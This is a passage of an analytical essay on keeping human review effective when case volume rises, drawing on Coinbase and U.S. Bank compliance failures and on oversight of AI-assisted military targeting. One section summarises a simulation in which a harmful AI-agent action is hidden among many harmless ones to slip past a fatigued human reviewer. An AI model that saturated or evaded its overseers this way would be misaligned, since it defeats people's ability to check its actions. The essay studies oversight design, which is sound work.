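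Coinbase told the regulator that it could clear the alerts by the end of February 2022. It hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" what remained, and in April it reported that the backlog was gone. But by March its own quality reviews had found serious problems with some of the contractors' work. In May it hired an audit firm to check three contractors, evidently companies, which had cleared about 73,000 alerts. It did not tell the regulator about the problems until July, when the auditors reported their results.

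| Work the auditors sampled | Failure rate in the sample | Alerts cleared in total |
|---|---|---|
| All three contractors | more than half | about 73,000 |
| One contractor, 186 alerts of one kind | 96% | about 11,000 |
| Another contractor, one kind of alert | 73% | about 41,000 |

The auditors checked only a sample of the 73,000 alerts. If the sample was representative, more than 36,500 of the alerts would have failed. The 96% and 73% rates each cover one kind of alert, and the contractors may have done better or worse on others. None of the rates applies to the rest of the 1,000 people, because Coinbase chose these three contractors for the audit after finding problems with contractors' work.

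A failed quality check also does not necessarily mean that a launderer was missed, since an analyst can close an alert correctly but leave the reasons out of the file. Coinbase decided to re-review all roughly 52,000 alerts that the two worst contractors had cleared. NYDFS does not say how many reportable cases the contractors missed. If one in 11 alerts deserved a report, as in U.S. Bank's re-examination, there would be about 4,700, though Coinbase's proportion could be very different. NYDFS did find examples of possible money laundering, drug trafficking and activity related to child sexual abuse material that Coinbase had at first missed because of the backlog.

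Haste may not explain the errors, because the contractors may have had plenty of time for each alert. If 1,000 people shared 100,000 alerts over 40 working days, each had to clear an average of 2.5 a day, or 7.5 if another 200,000 alerts arrived in that time. But some contractors may have started late or worked to much higher targets, and the order doesn't state how long they spent on each alert.

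NYDFS also reported that in January and February 2022, Coinbase's training did not suit such a large workforce and the company did not adequately track attendance. The contractors' quality checks did not always meet Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks.

The February deadline probably contributed to these failures, because a company that hires 1,000 people within weeks has little time to train them. Much of the harm from rushing may therefore have come from inadequate training, before the contractors reviewed any alerts. To separate the effects of training and pace, auditors would have to compare trained and untrained contractors working at the same pace, and the same contractors working at different paces.

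Of the four responses to overload, Coinbase chose to add reviewers, but it did not make sure that their work was good enough. This left it with a second backlog of alerts to re-review, about half the size of the first. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million to improve its compliance.

### U.S. Bank's cap on alerts

A bank can also avoid a backlog by raising fewer alerts. U.S. Bank did this for years, according to the *Statement of Facts* in a 2018 deferred prosecution agreement between its parent company and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The parent company accepted those facts as true.

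One part of the bank's monitoring software scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the software vendor's recommendation, the bank set it to raise a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of every alert above a certain level of risk. Although the bank was growing, it cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. Another part of the software applied 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six that raised the most.

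In internal memos, the bank usually explained the cuts to the monthly number as a way to move investigators to the rules, which were better at finding suspicious activity. But staff noted as early as 2005 that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". In 2012, the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators. In June 2013, its software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, possibly counting some of them twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

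A manager who watched only the backlog would have seen little wrong, because it included only alerts that the software had raised. From 2007, however, the bank ran what it called below-threshold tests on several of its rules. Investigators reviewed a sample of cases that had just missed the cut-off, treating them as alerts. In 2014 the bank hired a consultant, who checked samples of accounts that the limits had excluded.

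| Test | Cases checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, to October 2009 | 47 | 17 led to a report (36%) |
| The bank, year to November 2011, four rules | not stated | 30% to 80% led to a report |
| Consultant, accounts flagged by rules in 2013 | 68 | 26 without a reasonable explanation (38%) |
| Consultant, accounts flagged by score | 97 | 21 without a reasonable explanation (22%) |

The bank's memo on the first test gave the result as 26%, which does not match its own numbers. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports an average of 50% for the second test. If investigators had read a few more alerts from those rules, about half of them would have led to a report.

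Some staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank did not have enough investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed it, and did not account for the delay for those who had. The parent company later accepted that the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to deal with.

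In 2012, a new compliance officer told staff to stop limiting the number of alerts from the scoring software. In February 2013, they replaced the limit with a minimum score, but chose the score so that the software would still raise about 500 alerts a month. The caps on most of the rules stayed in place until 2014.

Another setting prevented any rule from raising a new alert on an account that had produced one in the past 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a report. A review of three rules in 2013 found that the setting had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

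FinCEN attributes 1,528 of U.S. Bank's late reports, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. Most of these reports came from re-examining six-month periods, so the full number was probably much higher. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty for these and other violations. It had already told the industry that it considered it reckless to cap alerts based on staffing, and it later penalised a former U.S. Bank official personally.

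### Whether unread alerts matter

A bank might argue that it loses nothing by ignoring alerts that are almost all false, and that its analysts can then study the rest more carefully. One of the consultant's estimates partly supports this argument. If U.S. Bank had kept its scoring software's limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of 500 from April 2006 to December 2008, it would have filed 561 more reports. Investigators would have had to read up to 16,500 more alerts, only about 3% of which would have led to a report.

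Whether those reports, about 17 a month, were worth the work depends on what they contained. If an alert takes an hour to review, three or four more investigators could have read the extra 500 alerts. A bank with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets could afford that, but as it worked further down the list, the cost would rise and the benefit would probably shrink.

The argument is weak for alerts just below a cut-off at which half of alerts lead to a report. But test results for those alerts do not apply to all the alerts a bank suppresses. Suppose a bank suppresses 10,000 alerts, and 40% of the 500 nearest the cut-off deserve a report, compared with 1% of the other 9,500. The bank is missing 200 + 95 = 295 cases. Someone who tested only the nearest 500 and applied their rate to all 10,000 would estimate 4,000.

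The bank therefore needs two samples of suppressed alerts. A sample from just below the threshold shows whether to lower it a little. A random sample of all suppressed alerts lets the bank estimate how many suspicious cases it is missing among them, but this sample has to be fairly large if such cases are rare. Reviewers should not know which alerts the software suppressed, or they may expect to find nothing. To find launderers that the software's rules overlook, the bank would also need a sample of customers the software never flagged.

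Even then, a report shows only that the bank was suspicious. A bank under investigation has good reason to report anything doubtful, which may have inflated the number of late reports from U.S. Bank's re-examination. The bank's own tests before April 2012 are harder to dismiss, because it had reason to hope they would find little.

### Software that ranks or closes alerts

A bank with too many alerts can use AI to rank them, so that analysts start with the most suspicious, or to close some without a person reading them. U.S. Bank's scoring software was an early form of ranking. The bank's tests show that a ranking can leave many suspicious cases below the cutoff if the bank sets the cutoff by how many alerts its staff can review. Because the tests were of older software, they don't show how well newer models rank alerts. FinCEN has said that it encourages innovation against money laundering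 but that "technology must be used properly".

Closing some alerts automatically could reduce missed cases if analysts spend the saved time on the remaining alerts. Suppose 10,000 alerts contain 900 cases that deserve a report, and analysts have 12 minutes for each alert. On the curve from Bartolucci and Vivo's model of checking, with κ at 2, they miss 67% of the cases, or about 600. Now suppose AI closes 7,000 of the alerts, including 45 of the 900 cases by mistake. With the same total time, analysts have 40 minutes for each remaining alert and miss 26% of the other 855 cases, or about 225. Total misses, including the 45 closed by AI, fall from about 600 to about 270.

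If the bank instead cuts its staff, so that analysts still have 12 minutes for each alert, they miss about 573 of the 855. Adding the 45 that the AI closed brings the total missed to 618, slightly more than before. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so neither its accuracy nor the number of alerts it closes shows whether the bank is missing more crime.

The bank also has to measure that accuracy fairly. A model is typically trained on analysts' past decisions. One trained on the decisions of Coinbase's worst contractors would tend to close the alerts they had wrongly closed, and would seem accurate when compared with their records. Its training data would also contain no decisions on alerts that a cap had suppressed. A better test would use cases that experienced investigators had decided independently, along with random samples of the alerts that the AI had closed.

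### Sanctions checks for ten-second payments

Banks also have to avoid handling money for people under sanctions. Many used to compare the names in each payment with the sanctions lists and have a person check any possible match. This is hard to do for instant payments, which have to reach the recipient within ten seconds. In *Implementing regulation for Instant Payments*, a question-and-answer article published by Payments Industry Intelligence, the European Commission said that many instant payments failed because of slow checks on each transaction.

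The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) changed how payment providers check instant euro payments for sanctions. Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* explains that since 9 January 2025, providers have had to check every day whether any of their own customers are on the EU's sanctions lists. They no longer screen the payer and the recipient against those lists during each transfer. The daily checks should still cover both, since each is a customer of a provider that must run them. Providers had until 9 October 2025 to be able to send instant payments, according to *Instant Payments* in ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime.

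EU lawmakers argued that the large majority of payments flagged by the old method did not involve anyone under sanctions. Suppose a customer shares a name with someone on the sanctions list and makes 20 payments a month. Under the old method, the software might stop all 20, and an analyst would have ten seconds to clear each one. Under the new method, an analyst can spend an hour comparing dates of birth and passport numbers, and the result holds until the list or the customer's details change.

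The change makes each provider depend on the other's checks, and a newly sanctioned person may be able to move money before their provider finds them. *SEPA and Instant Payments*, by the law firm HFW, says that UK providers were already screening their customers daily, and warns that EU providers may still face legal trouble if a forbidden payment goes through.

A bank can check a customer against a sanctions list in advance because the result doesn't depend on what the customer does later. But money laundering is usually visible only in a pattern of payments, such as thousands of small transfers between linked accounts. Banks can refuse some risky customers at the start, but they still have to examine the alerts that accepted customers generate.

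## Ways to keep review effective when volume rises

EU payment providers now check sanctions lists in advance, but most reviewers cannot do their checks ahead of time. Their organisations have to decide how many cases and which ones to send to reviewers, how long reviewers spend on each, and how to find out whether they are still catching errors.

### Limiting proposals to what people can examine

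In an Air Force experiment, AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some were wrong, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A general said people would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. If people check no faster than before, most of the extra plans will have to wait for review.

*Flow-by-Flow* caps the hours of review admitted, for example at 100 a week, rather than the number of cases, so a run of difficult cases cannot push the workload over the limit. Software measures and routes the submissions without judging their content, and reviewers take the admitted ones in order of entry. This puts a known limit on the backlog. If an office starts with 20 hours of waiting work and its admissions over any run of weeks never exceed the cap by more than 10 hours in total, its backlog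 cannot exceed 30 hours.

Suppressing alerts to keep volume manageable leaves some proposals unreviewed. At U.S. Bank, the payments had already gone through, so suppressing an alert in effect approved the payment without review.

Managers can also hide a cap. FinCEN found that U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer removed references to the alert caps from a 2013 presentation for the chief executive, and that the bank took steps to avoid disclosing the caps to its regulator. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. A cap would be harder to hide if the organisation had to report each week how many cases the cap excluded.

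### Sending people the cases where they help most

If a cap on reviews admits cases in order of arrival, reviewers spend as much time on easy cases as on hard ones. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out which cases software should refer to a person whose accuracy falls as her workload rises.

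In their model, software examines a batch of objects and estimates the probability p that each is hostile. It then either classifies the object itself or refers it to an operator. Each kind of mistake has a cost. The operator's error rates depend on w, the number of objects she receives in that round. Each object has a referral index:

R(p, w) = expected cost if the software decides − expected cost if the operator decides at load w.

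For a given load of w objects, the software should refer the w objects with the highest indices. To choose w, it adds up the indices of the objects it would refer at each possible load and picks the load with the largest total.

The table shows this rule applied with penalties of 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a missed hostile object. When the operator has time to follow a set procedure, she identifies 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6% of harmless ones. With 15 objects, she has time for 10, and the system labels the other 5 at random.

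| Chance that the object is hostile | Software decides | Operator with up to 10 objects | Operator with 15 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 2.16 |

The software should handle the 2% object itself, however busy the operator is. It should refer the 10% object only when the operator has time to spare, and the 40% object even when the operator is overloaded.

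Kaza and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated radar screen. In the first experiment, people classified 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in two-minute rounds to measure their error rates at each load. In the second, 14 other people worked under two policies. Under one, they always received seven objects chosen at random from a batch of 30. Under the other, which used the referral index, they rarely received more than nine. Costs were lower with the index, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. In separate computer simulations, the index cut costs by at least 15%.

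A simpler policy did almost as well in those simulations. It used the index to choose which objects to refer but always referred the same number. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right objects rather than from adjusting the number each round. An organisation that wants predictable shifts could probably keep the number constant and lose little, at least where batches resemble one another.

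The experiment tested the method under favorable conditions. The software's probabilities were accurate because the experimenters had generated the objects, and participants could rest between rounds. The researchers also excluded 10 of the 28 participants in the first experiment for completing less than 55% of their tasks. Those participants may have coped worst with a heavy load, so error rates in an ordinary workforce could be higher than those measured.

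*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) adds fatigue to a simulation of a person approving an AI coding agent's actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. If the software sends the reviewer all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. Sending 64% of the actions lowers that share to 42%. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers.

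The simulation also covers an attacker who hides one harmful action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the harmful one gets past the tired reviewer 40% of the time if the software refers 88% of routine actions for review, and never if it refers 26%. An enemy could try something similar against a targeting team by using decoys.

Some second-hand evidence comes from outside such simulations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reviewers found about 15% more true problems when they were sent selected cases than under blanket oversight, with the same low rate of false alarms.

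The referral index can account for reversibility by giving more weight to errors that are harder to undo. Weighting a wrongful strike much more heavily than a wrongly frozen account would send more strikes to people. *SARC* adds a timing test, under which referring a case is useless if the expected wait is longer than the time left to reverse the action. A desk with a two-hour wait can usefully review account freezes, but not transfers that become final in ten minutes.

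### Machine confidence and the commander's risk tolerance

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College apply similar reasoning to military targets. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, too many for analysts to inspect every detection. A controller would therefore decide which stages a person has to verify for each target.

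The controller has two inputs, the software's confidence in its detection and the risk tolerance the commander sets on a dial. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules then apply, one for each combination of categories, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every rule assigns minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1) human involvement, and the controller averages the four values. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

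At the maximum level of review, a person verifies the software's output at every stage, including detection, choice of weapon, and risk to civilians and friendly forces. At the moderate level, a person steps in only if the software's confidence or the risk assessment fails a strict threshold. At the minimum level, no one verifies the software's output at any of these stages. At every level, a human officer makes the final decision to fire.

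Keeping that last decision human preserves a veto, but a person still has to decide on every target. Lowrance and colleagues suggest authorising more officers and letting busy teams pass targets to others. They do not show how an officer would find a mistake in a file that nobody has checked before. The dial could also be hard to set, because a commander might turn it down near civilians and up when friendly troops are about to be overrun, and in a battle like the one in East Mosul both are true at once. The proposal is untested, and Lowrance and colleagues list experiments as future work.

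### When the machine is confidently wrong

An experimental Air Force program shows how badly such a controller could go wrong. Developers trained it to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle, but testers tried it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. It was correct about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Air Force Times dates the result to 2021.

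A planner who believed the program would expect 100 mistakes in 1,000 detections, but there would be 750. With a high risk tolerance, the Army controller would send all 1,000 to the final officer unverified. A stricter threshold would not help much, because the wrong detections have high scores too. The referral index has the same weakness. If the software puts an object's chance of being hostile at 2% when it is 40%, it keeps a case it should refer.

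Lowrance and colleagues recognise that classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data, such as winter scenes after training on summer ones. They recommend that analysts also examine sensor data without prompts from the software, because a target it misses receives no score. Analysts should also check some high-confidence detections. In a random sample of 50 detections scored at 90% confidence, they would find about 5 mistakes if the score were accurate and about 37 if the true accuracy were 25%. A sample of this size would reveal a large drop in accuracy within a day, but not a slight one.

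They would have to repeat it whenever the sensor, season or country changed. At first, Maven's image recognition had suitable training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven was of little use for monitoring refugees there until its developers added images of the country.

### A five-second minimum

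ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The military services and commanders could require a longer wait. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells or missiles would be exempt; some of these systems have to react within milliseconds. A commander could waive the minimum for operational need, and ARI wants Congress to be notified of each waiver.

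ARI bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not build even a minimal understanding of the situation. They improved with more time up to about seven seconds, but gained little beyond that. ARI also cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from foe. That research concerns outdated information, so it provides little evidence about how long an operator should think.

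Driving is also a loose comparison, because a driver looks at the road itself, while an officer approving a strike looks at a summary that may be wrong. In five seconds she can notice that the map shows the wrong city, but she cannot open the imagery and check its date. On Bartolucci and Vivo's curve with κ at 2, an officer reviewing for five seconds would catch about 0.3% of catchable errors. The curve was not designed for such short reviews, but it gives an idea of how little checking five seconds allows. ARI itself says that time is necessary but not sufficient, and that operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

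The accidents described earlier suggest that the proposed five-second minimum would rarely have made a difference. ARI says the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute. The captain of the *Vincennes* had more than three minutes. The rule would matter more for future weapons that would otherwise attack without any delay, because it would force the armed forces to justify removing a person from the decision.

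A law setting a five-second minimum review time would have to guarantee five seconds of a person's attention for each target. If it only required a five-second timer for each recommendation, the timers for five recommendations that appeared together could run at once, leaving the operator an average of one second for each.

ARI concedes that the delay would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. The exclusions address this problem for incoming missiles, but not for a fight between two groups of drones. The waiver could cover such a fight, but its use could become as routine as Talon Anvil's claims of self-defence.

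### Confirmation from separate data

A second check helps only if it can catch what the first one misses, as direct sensor data did for the missile-warning officers of 1980. If each of two checks misses a share m of bad proposals, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m).

If two checks each miss 20% of errors (m = 20%) and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 4% of errors get past both checks. If r is 0.5, 12% get past both. If r is 1, the second check misses every error the first one misses, so 20% get past both, the same as with one check alone.

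Shared data raises r. Suppose that out of 100 bad targets, 15 are bad because of a wrong database entry that both reviewers rely on. Each reviewer also overlooks 5 of the other 85 through inattention, so each misses 20 in total. Together they still miss all 15, plus an average of 0.3 of the others. Adding the second reviewer reduces the misses from 20 to about 15, whereas an independent one would reduce them to 4. Giving the two reviewers different ranks or different screens would not change this if they still relied on the same data.

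Reviewers can also have a stake in what they review. After a 2010 review, U.S. Bank's regulator said the bank's monitoring software had not been independently validated, because the person who validated it was also primarily responsible for it. According to FinCEN, the employee who managed the software continued to prepare its validations into 2013.

An organisation can measure how independent two checks are by giving both the same 100 cases that it knows to be bad. If each check misses 20 and their errors are independent, about 4 cases should get past both. If 15 get past both, the checks probably share a source of error.

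Separate confirmation takes time and resources. Someone may have to fly a drone past the building or telephone a person who knows it, and the target may leave in the meantime. Requiring two approvals also blocks more sound proposals. If each check wrongly stops 5% of them, two independent checks together stop almost 10%.

### Auditing every urgent case

An organisation can let urgent cases skip a check and still examine all of them afterwards, to correct the software and to find out whether each case was really urgent.

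Audits take more reviewer time as officers label more cases urgent. At the desk that receives 1.6 cases an hour and can clear two, auditing a tenth of its cases in full raises utilisation from 80% to 88% and the mean time to a decision from 2.5 hours to 4.2. If officers label 80% of cases urgent and all of those are audited, the desk has to do 2.88 reviews an hour, which exceeds its capacity. Audits therefore need their own staff. An organisation could charge the auditors' time to the office that used the label, which would give that office a reason to use it less.

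If an office keeps misusing the urgent label, its cases should go back to the ordinary queue for a while. Misuse should be measured by how many labels auditors find unjustified, not by how many the office used. Suppose one office marks 200 cases urgent during an attack, and auditors agree with 190. Another marks 40 in a quiet month, and auditors agree with 10. A limit of 100 labels would penalize the first office for having a real emergency but not the second, which mislabeled more cases.

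Auditors must not belong to the unit that wants the cases approved, and they need records from before the action. To judge a strike like the one at Karama, they would need to know how long crews had watched the building, who asked for more time, and how dangerous it would have been to wait an hour. The rule requiring notice to Congress of waived weapons reviews is a mild version of the same idea, but it requires an explanation rather than an audit.

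### Planted test cases and re-reviewed samples

An organisation can test whether reviewers are still catching errors by planting cases it knows to be bad and counting how many the reviewers approve. Caps and careful referral don't provide this information. Detecting a small change in the share approved takes many planted cases.

Suppose a manager wants to know whether the miss rate has risen from 2% to 4%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a change when there is none. The number of bad test cases she needs in each period is about

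7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen error chances. With 2% and 4%, this is 7.85 × 0.058/0.0004, or about 1,140. She would expect about 23 misses in the first period and 46 in the second. A rise from 20% to 40% would take only about 80 cases in each.

At 30 minutes a case, 1,140 tests take 570 hours, or more than 14 weeks of one reviewer's time. If a desk with 1.6 real cases an hour adds one test for every 20 of them, it needs about 14,250 working hours to finish, roughly seven years, and the added tests raise the mean time to a decision from 2.5 hours to 3.1. A team that reviews 1,000 nominations a day could add 50 tests a day and finish in 23 days, with about 5% more work. Large teams can therefore measure a small decline this way, but a small desk can at best detect a very large one.

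Testing reviewers is hardest to justify when the queue is overloaded, which is also when they are most likely to cut corners. Stopping the tests then would leave managers without evidence from the period they most need to know about. It is better to run a few tests all the time, pool the results from many reviewers, and reduce the number of real cases to make room for the tests.

Re-examining a random sample of real decisions adds nothing to the main queue if a second team does it, and the cases are certain to be realistic. But if one proposal in 100 is bad, that team has to re-examine 114,000 proposals to find 1,140 bad ones. It also has to work from separate data, or it will repeat the first team's mistakes.

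Planted test cases also give reviewers a reason to open the file when their software is almost always right. The tests have to look like real cases, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and be careful only with those. In a weapon system, the software must also prevent anyone from striking a planted target.

### Four arrivals an hour and capacity for two

None of these designs removes the shortage of reviewers. The table applies them to the overloaded desk described earlier, where four proposals arrive each hour and one reviewer, working at 80% utilisation, has time for 1.6 full reviews.

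| Design | What she examines before action, per hour | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on proposals | 1.6 in full | 2.4, blocked or let through by rule |
| Referral by risk and load | the 1.6 with the most to gain from review | 2.4 that the software decides alone |
| Army controller at minimum involvement | the final stage of all 4, for 12 minutes each | the software's work at the earlier stages |
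| Five-second minimum | all 4, for 12 minutes each | whatever a 12-minute review misses |
| Two independent reviews | 0.8, with two reviews each | 3.2 |
| Urgent route for a tenth of cases, with full audits | 1.2 in full | 2.4, plus 0.4 until the audit |
| One planted test in every 20 reviews | 1.52 in full | 2.48 |

The miss rates given earlier for Bartolucci and Vivo's curve were 37% for a full review and 67% for a 12-minute one. At those rates, if she gives all four proposals a 12-minute review, 67 of every 100 bad proposals get through. If she fully reviews 1.6 of the four, chosen at random, and the rest go ahead, 75 get through. If the system blocks the rest instead, only about 15 get through, but it also blocks 60% of the sound proposals without review.

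Referral works better if the software ranks proposals well. If the reviewer examines 80 of the 100 bad proposals, about 49 get through. But referral beats brief reviews of everything only if she sees more than half of the bad proposals. A program as badly calibrated as the one in the Air Force test might not rank them well enough for that.

### Redesigned oversight or slower decisions

An article in War on the Rocks argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present model of oversight and also use AI at its full speed, so they should redesign the oversight. AI could help by finding precedents, warning of trouble with allies, and acting as a permanent red team that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Governments would agree in advance which judgements to reserve for humans. One might be whether a lawful strike is wise, for instance if it would kill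 a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire.

An AI critic could give a reviewer a real objection to consider instead of a blank approval screen. The article acknowledges that software can restrict the options a commander sees, and that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time it saves. The critic would also need separate data. If it read the same outdated database entry for the Minab school, it would probably not object to the strike.

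An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues most strongly for speed in cyber defence. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first known use by attackers fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A team that takes two days to approve a repair will often be too late. The team can undo a mistaken repair to an isolated system, so it may be enough to review such repairs afterwards.

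The same article argues that a reviewer who cannot verify the machine's work adds delay without adding safety. Its example is a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered code changes into government systems for more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. An organisation in this position should either slow or narrow the system until reviewers can verify its work, or admit that the decision is automatic and hold the system's designers and commanders responsible.

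Others think the demand for speed is itself the mistake. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* blames targeting errors on the Air Force's "obsession with high operating tempo" and describes an ambition to hit 1,000 targets an hour. At 30 minutes per target, review would take 500 people working at all times, or 625 at 80% utilisation. Changing displays or referral rules can't close a gap that large, so the options are far fewer strikes or far less review.

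The two camps disagree less when each decision is considered separately. Defending a ship from missiles or a network from a break-in cannot wait, but a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years usually can. Commanders may want to hit many such buildings in the first hours of a war, while they still have the advantage of surprise, but they choose those targets beforehand and can finish checking them before setting the date.
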